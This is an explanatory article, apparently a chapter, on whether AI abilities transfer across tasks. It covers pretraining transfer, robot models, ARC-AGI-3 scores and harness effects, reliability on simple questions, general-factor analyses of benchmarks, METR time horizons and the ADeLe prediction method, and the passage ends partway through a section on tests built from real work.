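A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python gets a benefit worth about 142 million characters of Python, more than 470 times what it was given. With ten times as much Python, the benefit rises by only half, so the ratio falls to about 72. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the benefit by about 2.4.

Pretraining therefore helps most when a task has little data, which is encouraging for the many jobs that leave few records. But English text and Python are a favourable pair, because web text includes some code and many explanations of it, so the formula's numbers may not hold for other pairs of tasks. Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining could slightly harm small models that had plenty of Python to train on, an effect called negative transfer.

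Later work shows that the choice of pretraining data matters a great deal. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (Isik and colleagues, 2024) studied translation. When the pretraining text suited the languages involved, more of it steadily improved the translations. When it suited them less well, more pretraining sometimes made the translations worse while the model's prediction error kept falling, so a developer who watched only that error would have missed the decline.

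### Robots in new homes and new bodies

Robots are a better test of whether pretraining can help with something missing from its data. Web pages describe how to fold a shirt, but they don't include the motor commands. A vision-language-action model is first trained on pictures and text, then learns from recordings of robots to turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023), a robot model trained on web data as well as robot recordings, succeeded 62% of the time in situations absent from those recordings. Its predecessor, RT-1, which had learned mainly from robot data, succeeded 32% of the time. The two models did about equally well on familiar tasks. This suggests that knowledge from the web helped RT-2 in unfamiliar situations, although it was also a far larger model.

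Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested transfer to unfamiliar homes in *π0.5* (2025). In kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data, its two-armed wheeled robots had to put dishes in a sink, put away clothes and make beds. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and pictures and text from the web.

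The company varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104. The robots got further through their tasks as the number rose, and with 104 locations they did about as well on these chores as a version that had also trained in the test homes. Removing the web data mainly hurt performance with unfamiliar objects, which is evidence of transfer from text and pictures to movement.

These results are impressive, but Physical Intelligence ran the tests itself, in a small number of homes. It also gave credit for completing part of a task, so a robot could score well even if it left a plate on the counter. The robots had already practised the chores they did in the new homes, so the experiment shows generalisation to new places much more than to new tasks.

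Skills can also carry over from one robot body to another. The *Open X-Embodiment* project (2023) trained a model on combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Five research laboratories tested the model on their own robots, and its success rate was on average 50% higher than that of the methods developed for each robot. This is stronger evidence than a company's demonstration because independent laboratories ran the tests.

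In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that, in its own tests, its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could use a humanoid robot to perform tasks it had learned only on a pair of robot arms fixed to a table. The two robots have different joints and cameras, so the model can't have replayed the recorded movements.

Robot models have been changing quickly, and results from 2025 may understate what current ones can do. But the models in these experiments learned to move from recordings made on real robots, while a language model's developers can often start from existing text. Transfer from web data lets robot models do more with the same recordings, but none of these experiments shows that web data can replace them.

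## Tests built from unfamiliar or altered problems

Researchers running a transfer experiment know what each copy of a model trained on, but only the developers know this for the leading commercial models. Outsiders can instead give a model problems it is unlikely to have seen in any form, or change a simple problem slightly and check whether the model still solves it.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

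Chollet distinguishes skill at a task, which developers can increase with training data, from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Two programs might play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. They have the same skill, but by this definition the first is much more intelligent, as long as it didn't start with more knowledge of similar games. If it needed only ten hands because it had already practised a thousand similar games, most of its skill came from that earlier practice.

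Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to limit that advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, describes the series in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule and requires only very basic knowledge, such as that objects hold together and that shapes can be symmetrical. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

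Making language models larger did little to raise their scores. Scores improved when models began, during the test, either to reason step by step or to train briefly on each puzzle's examples. The second technique reached 53.5% in a 2024 competition. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, was released in March 2025. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, but by April 2026 the foundation considered leading models excellent at this kind of reasoning.

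### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

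One game, code-named tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, learned to play it in a version of the test that let the model write and run programs. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move, and used another program to check its predictions against what it observed. A person would probably learn the game in similar steps, but without writing them down.

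The designers tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They checked whether one program could solve two of the games and be no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games probably had too much in common. The idea is close to Kolmogorov complexity, since two games with a shared pattern have a short joint description. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million moves, to make sure luck alone could not complete any level after the first.

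A system scores well only if it completes levels in about as few actions as people need. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.2%, according to The Decoder. Astra scored 62.7% in September.

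Astra also scored 99.9% on the same hidden games in a different harness. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model and the model's actions back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. The table shows Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning.

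| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well at every setting when its earlier reasoning was preserved, but its scores varied from 17.5% to 62.7% when it wasn't. Its main difficulty in the Standard harness therefore seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would have similar trouble, even if they were good at mazes. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, perhaps because Astra didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

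TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness, but its headline overstates the harness's role. ARC Prize describes the adapter as supplying memory and no information about the games. OpenAI had already tried the same two features on Sol, which then scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder. If those features alone solved the games, Sol should have scored about as high as Astra.

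Sol's figure needs some caution because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold improvement, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%. OpenAI may have started from a score on a different set of games. Even so, the gap between 38.3% and 99.9% is large enough to suggest that most of the difference between Sol and Astra comes from the models.

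A low score can thus reflect poor memory as well as poor learning. In one game, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI turned the two features on. Poor memory may also have caused some of the failures in March, in which case the models of that time were better at learning than a score of 0.5% suggests.

Whether the higher score is fair depends on how it is used. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects to it because rival developers can't use the adapter. In The Decoder's report on Sol, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do when it can use its own memory features.

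### Learning during the test or before it

Astra's results are impressive by Chollet's standard. In the adapter at the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. Astra also invented a compact notation for the rules and plans in each game. A system that was adapting to something new would behave this way.

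But counting actions doesn't account for a model's training before the test. A person who has played a thousand puzzle games needs fewer moves to learn the next one, and the same could be true of a model trained on a thousand artificial games.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles are very different from any in the training data. As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI puzzles represent colours by numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the test's name nor the colour code.

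This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because many of the puzzles are public. It is weaker evidence that this training explains the high scores, since a model could learn the colour code from a few web pages.

ARC Prize says that models can't memorise the ARC-AGI-3 games because it keeps a set of them hidden. This prevents memorisation, but developers could still train models on similar games, which they could generate in large numbers because a computer can check automatically whether a player has won. The jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months could come from such practice, from a real ability to adapt to new games, or from both. A model might learn from thousands of artificial games how to explore any small game efficiently, and then adapt to each new one, without becoming much better at learning anything else.

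Developers could settle much of this by training two copies of a model, one with artificial puzzle games and one without, and testing both on the hidden set. If the copy trained without them did nearly as well, the ability would have to come from something other than those games. Outsiders could sort the hidden games by how closely they resemble the public ones and see whether scores fall as the resemblance weakens. They could also write new games after a model's training ends, using an unfamiliar form such as a machine whose state the player learns only from written readings. A model that learns efficiently should need few extra actions in the new form, while one that relies on practice with coloured grids should do much worse.

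Anthropic has tried to separate memory from discovery in this way using software bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the company tested nine models on 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Each model received the unrepaired code and had to produce an input that triggered the bug. The researchers also asked the models about the bugs without showing them the code, and included made-up bugs to catch false claims of memory. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. The table shows how many bugs three of the models found in the code.

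| Model | Nine bugs that no model recalled | The other 12 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 5 | 10 |

The newest of these models found more of the bugs that none of them could recall, so its improvement is probably not just memory. It found a larger share of the other 12, which suggests that having seen them before helped. However, Opus 4.5 also found a larger share of those 12 even though it recalled none of the 21, so they may just be easier to find. The numbers are also small, and a model may have learned something useful from a bug report that it can't describe when asked.

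ARC Prize does not treat Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The chief executive's decisions have neither. Astra's scores are strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but much weaker evidence about its ability on tasks with no clear test of success.

### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

Another kind of test uses problems that are easy from the start. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 18 models on elementary questions. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Another asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

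Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A family counts as reliably solved only if the model answers each of its four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

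The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail on simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. They chose the questions in May and June 2026, and Google says leading models improved significantly on the exam over the following months.

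Requiring a model to be right on every attempt also inevitably lowers its score compared with a single attempt, because small error rates add up. If a model has a 99.5% chance of being right on each attempt and its errors are independent, it has about a 92% chance (0.995^16) of being right 16 times in a row. The best score on the exam could therefore come from a model that gets only one answer in 200 wrong.

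But the leading models made more mistakes than that. If errors were independent, a model that got 98% of attempts right would answer all 16 correctly in about 72% of families (0.98^16), and a model that got 96% right would do so in about 52%. The top five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. A model that gives 16 answers in each of 136 families and gets 2% wrong makes about 44 mistakes. Scattered at random, these would affect about 38 families, but a model that scores 92.4% has mistakes in only about ten.

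The concentration of errors matters because two models that both average 98% can be very different. Suppose one model errs at random on 2% of questions of every kind. Another gets every question about reading a dial wrong, and these make up 2% of the test, but it answers everything else correctly. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the first model's error rate to about 0.1%, but it wouldn't help the second. The second model would also do much worse in a control room full of dials.

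Knowing which cases a model gets wrong is therefore more useful than knowing its average score, and families of related prompts also help explain why it gets them wrong. A model that answers the original but fails every variation may have relied on an incidental detail. If it fails all four prompts on every attempt, it probably lacks the skill. If its mistakes change between attempts, it has the skill but uses it unreliably.

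The top five models solved every family on this exam when Kelly and colleagues allowed them four attempts, so the leading models' failures seem to come mostly from unreliability. Across the exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because the models misread the picture at the start and further reasoning doesn't correct the mistake.

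This weakness is compatible with Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3, because those games use flat grids of coloured squares to keep perception simple, so that the difficulty lies in the reasoning. A model can therefore work out the rules of an unfamiliar maze in fewer moves than most people and still miscount the mugs in a photograph.

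## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. When Google released Gemini 3, for example, it published a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model had the best results to date, as Epoch AI notes. A single underlying ability would explain this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. A model that can learn an unfamiliar maze but miscounts coffee mugs, for instance, seems to have several abilities rather than one.

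### Correlations and components

The correlation between two benchmarks measures how closely models' scores on one follow their scores on the other. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. A correlation matrix lists this number for every pair of benchmarks. In this invented matrix, every pair has a correlation of 0.8:

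| | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Law | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis summarises such a matrix by finding the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. For these three benchmarks, it works as follows:

1. Rescale each benchmark so that its variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1. The total variance is then 3.
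2. Add up each model's three scores. The variance of this sum is the three variances plus twice the correlation of each pair: 3 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 7.8.
3. Divide by 3, because the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. Without this rule, larger weights alone would increase the variance. The result is 2.6.
4. Divide 2.6 by the total variance of 3, which gives 87%.

No other weights give a variance above 2.6, so this sum is the first component. It accounts for 87% of the variance, so a single number for each model, much like its average score, contains most of the information in the three scores. The other 13% covers differences such as a model being better at law than at coding.

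If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. This share is 33% for three benchmarks even when they are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67% with three benchmarks but 54% with twelve, so percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks are not directly comparable.

Psychologists call a dominant dimension of this kind a general factor. Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904, after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

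### One factor or several

A single general factor usually explains at least as much of the variance in language models' benchmark scores as it does in people's test scores. Krakauer cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, in which this factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models, it accounted for 90% across five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

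Epoch AI used a more varied set of benchmarks, including tests of operating a computer and understanding video, and found that the first component accounted for about half of the variance. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look more regular than it is.

Krakauer also divided models by release date to see whether the general factor was getting stronger. The table shows the results for four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

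| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is hard to interpret because the last figure comes from only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, because scores from so few models tend to line up by chance. Krakauer treats the last period as descriptive for much the same reason.

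The earlier fall has better support. Across all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising. Another possible cause is the rise in average scores from 59% to 80%. When most models are near the top of a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink and random errors make up more of the variation, which weakens the correlations even if the models are no more specialised.

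Other researchers have found several factors instead of one. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next fragment of text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance in scores.

This result may mostly describe the same pattern as the other studies in a different way, although it seems to contradict them. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above the first principal component would explain at least 58% of the variance. Principal component analysis puts as much variance as possible into that component, whereas Burnell and colleagues used factor analysis and rotated the factors so that each task depended mainly on one of them. Their three factors were also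 correlated with one another, as they would be if a general factor lay behind them all. The model fitted the data rather poorly, although a second method that copes better with small samples gave similar groups of tasks.

Their result on instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, is harder to explain with a single ability. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), as one would expect if training could improve one ability while damaging another. The models also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

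Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared the possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They tested how well each structure predicted answers they had held back. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

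| Structure | AUC | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A separate factor for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The combined structure did best, but only slightly better than unrelated factors. A model's general level adds little once you know how it does on other questions from the same benchmark. The general factor is still needed, because unrelated factors can't explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Many of the 4,000 entries are slightly modified copies of a few base models, so the sample contains fewer independent models than its size suggests.

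### Why one component need not mean one ability

Households with expensive cars tend to have more bathrooms and take longer holidays. A component analysis of all three would show a strong general factor, but a better car doesn't cause a household to have more bathrooms. The factor reflects income, which pays for each separately.

Developers' budgets could make benchmark scores rise together even if the skills tested are unrelated. Suppose that mathematics, coding and law are entirely separate skills, and that a model's score on each is proportional to what its developer spent on that skill. One developer spends $10 million on each skill, and three others spend $20 million, $30 million and $40 million on each. Every correlation between the scores is then 1, and the first principal component accounts for 100% of the variance, even though improving one skill does nothing for the others. Researchers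 could see that the skills were separate only if a developer stopped spending on law and its law score stopped rising.

Krakauer lists three features of real models that could produce such a pattern. Later models are better at nearly everything because developers design each one to improve on the last. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they pick up many of the same things. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and work on all of them at once.

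A wide spread of release dates can by itself greatly raise the correlation between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks, but it warns that the figure depends heavily on which models are included. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025. Almost any test would rank the 2019 models below the 2025 ones, so two benchmarks with this range will produce similar overall rankings even if they differ on which of this year's models is best.

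Larger models could also score higher on every benchmark even if no shared ability underlies the scores. In Michaud and colleagues' model of learning, skills are separate and a network learns the most common ones first, so a larger network learns the same skills as a smaller one, plus some rarer ones. These extra skills would raise its scores in mathematics, coding and law.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that people's test scores might be correlated because each test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them. On this view, the general factor is a summary, like a price index, and doesn't cause anything. For language models, reading the question correctly could be one of those shared processes, since every written benchmark requires it.

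Both the shared-ability and the separate-skills hypotheses therefore predict a large first component, so the remaining variation might be more informative. Epoch AI found a second component, which it calls "Claudiness". It has high weights on tasks where a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weights on video and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models.

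Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for separate skills, because Anthropic's focus on coding tasks that a model carries out by itself did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That interpretation is reasonable, but the component was barely larger than random data would give. The interpretation is also compatible with a large shared ability, since a developer could add specialised skills to a model that is already good at most things.

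### Taking out release date and size

To check how much of the general factor comes from later models being better, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive. So models that were unusually good at mathematics for their release date also tended to be unusually good at coding and science.

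This rules out the simplest explanation, that scores rise together only because time passes. Model size could still explain the pattern, because a large model and a small one released in the same month will differ in their scores on every benchmark. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. In the paper's statistical model, size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this analysis, and the statistical model predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than an alternative that took its capabilities directly from principal components.

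Kearns's result shows that the general factor isn't a reliable measure of a distinct ability. A shared ability could still exist, because making a network larger may be how developers increase it. In that case, removing the effect of size would also remove the effect of the shared ability the researchers were looking for.

Removing the general factor can also mislead, because the calculation tends to make the remaining correlations negative. If five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, the leftover parts of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its general level on some benchmarks must be below it on others. The average correlation between the leftovers is then about −0.25 whatever the models are like. When Krakauer removed the general factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He suggests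 that gains in one capability come at the expense of another, but the calculation would produce most of this pattern without any such trade-off.

Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with coding (0.53). There may be groups of related skills within the general factor, although 19 models are too few to establish them firmly.

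### A benchmark that nobody prepared for

Epoch AI proposes an unusual test that would show how closely scores on a new benchmark follow the general factor. For example, a research group could invent a notation for knitting patterns, write 200 questions in it, and keep them all offline. Each question would come with a full explanation of the symbols. No developer would have trained a model on this notation or had any reason to.

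The correlation between general scores and knitting scores would be high if both depended on a shared ability and low if they depended on separate skills. An intermediate correlation would suggest that some of what models learn carries over, and its size would roughly indicate how much.

If the sample included models from 2019 to 2026, the newest would probably do best under either hypothesis, because they are better at following any written explanation. Comparing models of similar age and size would be fairer, but it would leave fewer models to test and make the estimate less precise. With 20 models and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

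The correlation could also be low because every model scored close to zero or close to 100%, leaving little difference to compare. The group could avoid this by including questions of varied difficulty and by testing each model several times to measure how much its score varies by chance.

Even then, the group couldn't be sure that its notation was unusual for the models, which may have practised thousands of similar notations. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when leading models do badly on them. If so, the well-known "unusual" tests are a biased sample that makes abilities look more separate than they are.

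ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to this design, but developers had months to train on similar games before Astra scored highly. Only the first test of existing models on a new benchmark avoids that problem, so researchers would have to keep creating new benchmarks.

The evidence from the transfer experiments doesn't depend on an unusual benchmark. Hu and colleagues found that training on mathematics and coding did little to improve performance in law, medicine and finance. This is consistent with a large general factor, since developers may have trained the same models on all those subjects.

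### How task length compares across domains

Benchmark percentages are difficult to compare because 70% on one test may be harder to achieve than 90% on another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task.

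METR first estimated these horizons for software and research tasks. Its July 2025 paper, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, extends the method to other fields, using nine existing benchmarks with published scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It assumes that a model's odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. On METR's own tasks, that factor was about 1.8. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

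Where METR had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it found the horizon and factor that best fitted them. Where it had only a total score, it assumed a factor of 1.8 and calculated the horizon that would produce that total. For multiple-choice tests, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

| Domain | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubled every 2 to 6 months |
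| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driving software | not directly comparable | 0.6 doublings a year |

Because these levels go out of date within months at such rates of growth, the comparison between domains is more useful. A horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is two minutes, so a model that could handle a long programming task would typically fail at a few minutes of clicking through ordinary office software. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the text-based fields but improving about as quickly.

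Inaccurate clicking may have caused much of that gap. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had planned the right steps. If clicking was the main problem, fixing it could have raised the score quickly without any improvement in reasoning. But clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models were also far behind on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying text instead of looking at a picture of it.

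Driving improved much more slowly. The time Tesla's software can drive before a person takes over grows by about half each year (0.6 doublings), while a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold. METR's driving data came from a website that combines drivers' reports with data from tracking apps, and people may use the software mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so Tesla's rate is a poor measure of learned driving in general.

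The slow rate for Tesla's software shows that the same broad method can progress at very different speeds on different tasks. It is weak evidence about whether skills within a single model are separate, because Tesla's software and the language models are different systems. The similar growth in software, mathematics and science could come from a shared ability, but it could also come from developers investing heavily in all three.

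Time horizons don't suit every task. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Finding one detail in a long video takes few extra steps, so length hardly affects difficulty, and METR left video out of the comparison. Some human times were also rough. For one set of mathematics problems, the author timed himself on 28 questions.

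The choice of benchmarks is probably a bigger limitation. Tests that are cheap to run and mark are also easy to train on, so METR expects them to be easier for models than real work in the same field. It also notes that these benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Predicting results on unseen tasks

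If tasks draw on a limited set of abilities, we should be able to predict how a model will do on a new task from the abilities that task needs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, called ADeLe. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

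ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains, since ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written descriptions of each level, and people who checked a sample largely agreed with its ratings.

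For example, in one well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might need level 4 at understanding other minds and level 0 at quantitative reasoning. A model with an ability of 5 in quantitative reasoning but 2 in understanding other minds would probably fail, because its ability to understand other minds is below the level the puzzle needs.

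A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure success on logic at level 3, for example, Zhou and colleagues used only questions where no other demand was above 3. Otherwise a model might fail because the question also needed expert chemistry. Unlike in the factor studies, a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample.

To make the predictions, they trained a small statistical program for each of 15 models. Each program used a question's 18 ratings and how hard the answer was to guess to estimate the probability that the model would get it right. The table shows how well the programs did on questions they had not seen. AUROC is the same measure as Hardy and colleagues' AUC, and the calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates.

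| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training the predictor | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

On an unseen benchmark, the program would rank a success above a failure about three times in four. Its predictions are therefore useful, but far from certain for any single question. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did as well as the program on familiar tasks, slightly worse on new tasks (0.79), and much worse on new benchmarks.

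Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the 2025 paper are AUROC values of 0.88 and 0.87, but an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right. Those values are also for questions from familiar tasks, so the lower figures in the table are a safer guide for unfamiliar ones.

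The method works to some extent on unseen benchmarks, which is evidence against an extreme version of the separate-skills hypothesis, in which every task needs its own unrelated skill. If that version were true, ratings on general scales wouldn't help predict results on a new task. Some of the method's success probably comes from recognising that hard questions are hard for every model, which doesn't require a detailed account of abilities.

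The profiles also reflect more than one ability. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step were clearly better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. Small models with this training could be strong at reasoning but weak on facts. Models trained to reason also seemed better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested that.

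Benchmark scores may also rise together because different benchmarks require some of the same abilities. Using ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks require abilities other than the one they are meant to measure. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning was also substantially demanding on most of ADeLe's other scales. If a logic test and a law test both require careful reading and general knowledge, a model that improves at those will score higher on both, even if its logical reasoning and knowledge of law don't improve.

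The questions that Zhou and colleagues collected were all in text, and few required much social or spatial reasoning. They have much more in common with a new written exam than with a nurse's shift or a plumber's visit, so the success rates on unseen benchmarks may not hold for that kind of work.

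## Tests on samples of real work

A nurse's shift or a plumber's visit is hard to turn into a test, but researchers can imitate a lot of office work fairly closely. They can give a model a request and the files that go with it, then ask someone who does the job whether the result is good enough to use.

### What a sample of work can show

Researchers can estimate how much of a list of tasks a model can do by testing it on a random sample from that list. If they draw 500 tasks at random from O\*NET's list of nearly 19,000 and a model succeeds on 300, its success rate across the whole list is probably between 56% and 64%. Getting 300 of 500 exam questions right wouldn't support such an estimate, because exam writers choose questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones rather than drawing them from a list of things people do.

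The tasks are drawn from a list called the sampling frame, and the estimate applies only to tasks on that list. The result also depends on who grades the work and what standard it has to meet to count as a success.

### Thousands of job tasks rated by workers

The broadest test of this kind comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, describe how they ran it:

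1. GPT-4 went through 18,786 O\*NET tasks and estimated whether a language model could save at least 10% of the time each one takes. It kept 11,768, or 62.6%.
2. GPT-5 turned these tasks into realistic scenarios of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed to produce a written answer.
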